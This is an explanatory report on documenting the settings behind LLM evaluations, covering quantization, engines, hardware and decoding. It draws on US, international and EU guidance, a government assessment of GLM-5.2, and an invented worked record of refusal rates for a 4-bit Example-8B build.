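Draft US guidelines included a request for developers to provide a "methodological description" of their evaluations. The Stanford University institute HAI called this too vague in its *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) and recommended listing the necessary items, including prompts and inference parameters.

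The US standards agency, NIST, has since drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

Government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on that draft in July. Their *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record the model version, provider, sampling settings, prompt templates and exact code version, and to keep full logs. It notes that answers can vary at temperature 0 because of batching, and that quantization may differ between providers.

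But the guidance calls only for "any known serving details". It does not list the number format, engine version, cache precision or hardware as items to record, and it does not call for a noise floor. An evaluator could follow it and still leave readers unable to tell which build produced a score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing a small set of results with the developer's published scores to detect whether quantization or a faulty engine has degraded a model. This should catch a large fault, such as a wrong template, but a build can match the developer's accuracy and still refuse fewer requests. The network's document gives no advice on detecting such a shift because tests of refusals and other behavioural tendencies are outside its scope.

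Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers can show that an evaluation is reproducible by giving the EU's AI Office details of the "computational environment", among other things. They can support the evaluation's accuracy by disclosing "environmental parameters" and rerunning the evaluation under different conditions. The measures on model reports, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require developers to describe how they ran their evaluations and how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings.

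Neither the glossary nor these measures mention number formats or engines. The glossary's examples of different versions of a model differ in fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. The list is not exhaustive, so a quantized build could count as another version, but there is no explicit instruction for a developer that tested a BF16 build and served an FP8 one to report the difference. The code also requires methods that match the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That is a reason to test the build that users will get, although the examples given there concern matters such as tools, prompts and computing time.

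### An official evaluation of GLM-5.2

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) disclosed more than the guidance requires when it tested a Chinese open-weight model in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI ran the FP8 version on its own cloud servers, with H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. CAISI chose FP8 over the 16-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve FP8 to users. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, context length, system prompt and several other settings. The assessment also gives the prompt used for mathematics problems and notes that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

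The report does not name the engine or its version, or give the cache precision or batch size, so another laboratory could repeat the test only approximately.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own results on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 problems to rule out configuration errors and a significant loss from quantization. This is good evidence against a large fault but weaker evidence about small losses, because CAISI's GPQA score has a standard error of 2 points. It does not address refusals. The safeguard results, including those on 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, are therefore results for the FP8 build. Claiming the same refusal rates for the 16-bit version would require running it on the same requests.

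### A completed record

The record below describes an invented test of an invented model, Example-8B. The evaluator sent the same 600 harmful requests to the BF16 original and to one 4-bit build.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Example-8B-Instruct, revision 2; SHA-256 hashes of both sets of files in the appendix |
| Format and quantizer | Original: BF16. Build: GPTQ, 4-bit integers in groups of 128, output layer at 16 bits; 512 chat samples as calibration data; quantizing script in the repository |
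| Activations and cache | BF16 for both; prefix caching off |
| Engine | vLLM 0.22.1, same container for both; launch commands in the repository |
| Kernels | Marlin for the 4-bit matrix multiplications, FlashAttention for attention, from the server log; batch-invariant mode off |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB |
| Batching | Up to 16 requests at a time |
| Template | The developer's template, applied once; identical token IDs sent to both builds; no system prompt |
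| Decoding | Greedy; all penalties off; at most 1,024 new tokens, a limit that 4 replies reached |
| Scoring | Two judge models, with their own files and settings listed; blind human labels for 150 replies |
| Repeats | Three runs per build, each with a restart and a new request order |
| Noise floor | Labels that differed between pairs of runs: 6, 7 and 9 for the original; 8, 10 and 12 for the 4-bit build |
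| Result, first runs | Original: 432 refusals (72.0%). Build: 390 (65.0%). The build lost 66 refusals and gained 24 |
| Result, other runs | Changes of −6.7 and −7.3 points |
| Per-item results | One row per request and run, with both judges' labels; full replies available to safety researchers on request |

The hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. It changes if someone replaces the file under the same name, so a reader can use it to check that a downloaded copy is the one the evaluator tested. The calibration entry matters because a different calibration set would produce a different build.

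The judges need their own entries because they are also language models, and changing their numeric setting could change the labels even if the replies stayed the same. The evaluator withholds the full replies because some contain harmful instructions, but anyone can repeat the paired test using only the labels.

The labels of 90 of the 600 requests (15%) differed between the two builds, compared with at most 12 (2%) between two runs of the same build, so restarts and batching are unlikely to explain the difference. The formula for paired results gives a standard error of √90 / 600, or 1.6 points, for the change, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from 3.9 to 10.1 points.

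### One result, three claims

The same 65% refusal rate could appear in a claim about the build, the model or a served system, but each claim needs different evidence.

| Subject | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Build | "This GPTQ build of Example-8B refused 65.0% of 600 harmful requests, 7.0 points fewer than the BF16 original in the same engine (95% interval 3.9 to 10.1)." | The paired results, repeats and noise floor in the record |
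| Model | "Example-8B refuses fewer of these requests at 4 bits." | Similar drops in several 4-bit builds from different quantizers, in more than one engine, and on a second set of prompts |
| Served system | "From 2 to 6 November 2026, Host A's endpoint for Example-8B refused 65% of these requests." | Requests to that endpoint on each of those days, with the host fixed and fallbacks off |

The record supports only the first wording. Even if Host A downloaded the same GPTQ file, its other settings could differ, so the evaluator would have to test Host A's endpoint.

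Suppose the evaluator's summary reads, "4-bit quantization makes Example-8B unsafe." This claim is too broad because the test covered only one 4-bit build, and another quantizer might produce no shift. "Unsafe" is also too strong because the original model already complied with 28% of the requests, and a refusal rate does not measure how much harm the replies could do.

Before rewriting the sentence, the evaluator tests two more builds. An AWQ build in vLLM refuses 71.3% of the requests. A Q4_K_M build in llama.cpp refuses 72.3%, compared with 72.2% for a 16-bit file in the same program. For both, the 90% interval for the change lies within the 5-point margin the evaluator set in advance. An accurate summary would be: "One of three 4-bit builds of Example-8B refused 7.0 points fewer harmful requests than its original. The other two stayed within 5 points of theirs."

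An evaluator can also overclaim by reporting that quantization has no effect. If the GPTQ build's refusal rate had been 1 point lower, with a 90% interval from 6 points lower to 4 points higher, the result would not support "quantization does not affect refusals". The evaluator could write only that the test detected no shift and could not rule out a drop of up to 6 points.

### Cost, trade secrets and deployed systems

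Most entries in the sample record take almost no work, because the evaluator can copy them from the launch command and the server log. The repeats and the extra builds take much more. Three runs of each build produce 3,600 replies instead of 1,200, and two judges have to label them all. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise is an open question. A reasonable answer is to require the easy entries from everyone, and the repeats and extra builds only when the claim depends on them.

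Companies may also regard their kernels, batching methods or hardware as trade secrets. This does not justify omitting the format of a downloaded open-weight file from an evaluation, since anyone can inspect the file. The objection is more serious for a closed service, where such details could reveal the company's costs or help its competitors.

A system fingerprint would solve part of this problem because it can show that something has changed without revealing what. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers include one with every response. Users would then know when to repeat a test, although they would have to trust the provider to change the fingerprint every time it changed the system. Under the EU code, the European Commission allows developers to remove sensitive commercial information from published summaries, while the AI Office can obtain fuller documentation. This protects the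 company, but independent researchers still cannot check the setting.

A third objection is that users care about the system they use, not about its weights. For a bank that sends every request to one endpoint, testing that endpoint is more useful than comparing GPTQ and AWQ. But the bank still needs to record the dates, settings and any fingerprint, or it can't tell whether last month's result applies to this month's service.

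The objection is weaker for open models, because they have no single deployed system. CAISI tested an FP8 build to try to match what Z.ai's users receive. It did not query Z.ai's service, and it warned that results there might differ, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Other users run the same model on their own machines, with their own prompts and without Z.ai's filters. For them, CAISI's results could be more informative than results from Z.ai's service.

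### A minimum record and a fuller one

The minimum record is enough for ordinary benchmark results when models differ widely. Evaluators should use the fuller record for claims about safety, including refusals and bias, and for small score gaps. A gap is small if it is within the error bar or no larger than the differences engines can cause. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, a gap of 3 or 4 points is small, since single numerical changes moved scores by up to 3.5 points in the engine experiments.

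| | Minimum record | Fuller record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact file and hash, number format, quantizer | Quantizer options, calibration data, formats of the separate parts |
| Software and hardware | Engine and version, GPU type, launch command | Kernels, cache precision, batching, container |
| Prompts and decoding | Template, system prompt, all decoding parameters | Exact token IDs, stop reasons, answer lengths |
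| Scoring | Grading code or judge model | Judge's numeric setting, human labels, agreement rates |
| Repetition | Number of runs and an error bar | Noise floor for every build, with restarts and reordered requests |
| Comparison | Per-item results | Paired test, equivalence margin, other builds and a second engine |

For a served model, the minimum record lists the provider, model identifier, test dates and request parameters instead of the file, engine and hardware. The fuller record adds repeated tests on different days, response metadata and, for an open model, a comparison with a local copy.

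Per-item results belong in the minimum record because they take up little space and cannot be reconstructed from a total. With them, a reader who has another build can run the paired comparison without repeating the original test. Evaluators who can't test more builds or a second engine can still publish a safety result, as long as they limit the claim to the build and setting they tested.
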